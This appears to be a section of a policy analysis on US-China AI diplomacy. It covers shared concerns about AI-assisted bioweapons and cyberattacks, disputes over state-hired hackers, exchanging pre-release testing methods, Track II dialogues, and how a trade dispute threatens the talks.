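### The case for hope, and the doubts

People who expect more from the talks point first to dangers that both governments want to avoid. Bessent has named biological weapons and cyberattacks by groups that no government controls, and Chinese scholars have written about the same threats.

The two governments disagree about who counts as a non-state attacker. American prosecutors say Chinese contractors have hacked for the Ministry of State Security, while Beijing blames criminals for Volt Typhoon. If the United States used the channel to report an AI-assisted attack by a company in Sichuan, it might be asking for help from the government that hired the company. Cooperation should be easier against groups that both governments already want to stop, such as terrorists seeking a pathogen.

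Another modest hope is that the two countries will exchange testing methods. Abiri and Bessent both want them to discuss what developers should do before releasing a system. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that simply talking about how each country sees the risks was the "low-hanging fruit".

Track II dialogues give officials something to start from. Experts can draft a scale of AI incidents, for example, without committing their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held their dialogue since 2019, and had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi made their statement. The scholars may not have brought about that statement, since officials had their own reasons to worry. Yuyuan Tantian consulted Track II participants for its post and reported that people involved were more optimistic than a few months earlier, though it had reason to find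 optimism as a state-run account writing just after a successful summit.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is among the sceptics. He told a panel at the Council that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

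McGuire is probably right about limits on AI development, but he may be too pessimistic about the channel. The two governments could define an incident and appoint people to answer the line without either country falling behind in AI. Competition would therefore not justify failing to take even these steps by the middle of 2027.

The more immediate danger is a trade dispute. Bessent and He run the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures over the chip controls of 16 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, which gives them one more chance to separate the AI talks from the trade talks before the truce expires.
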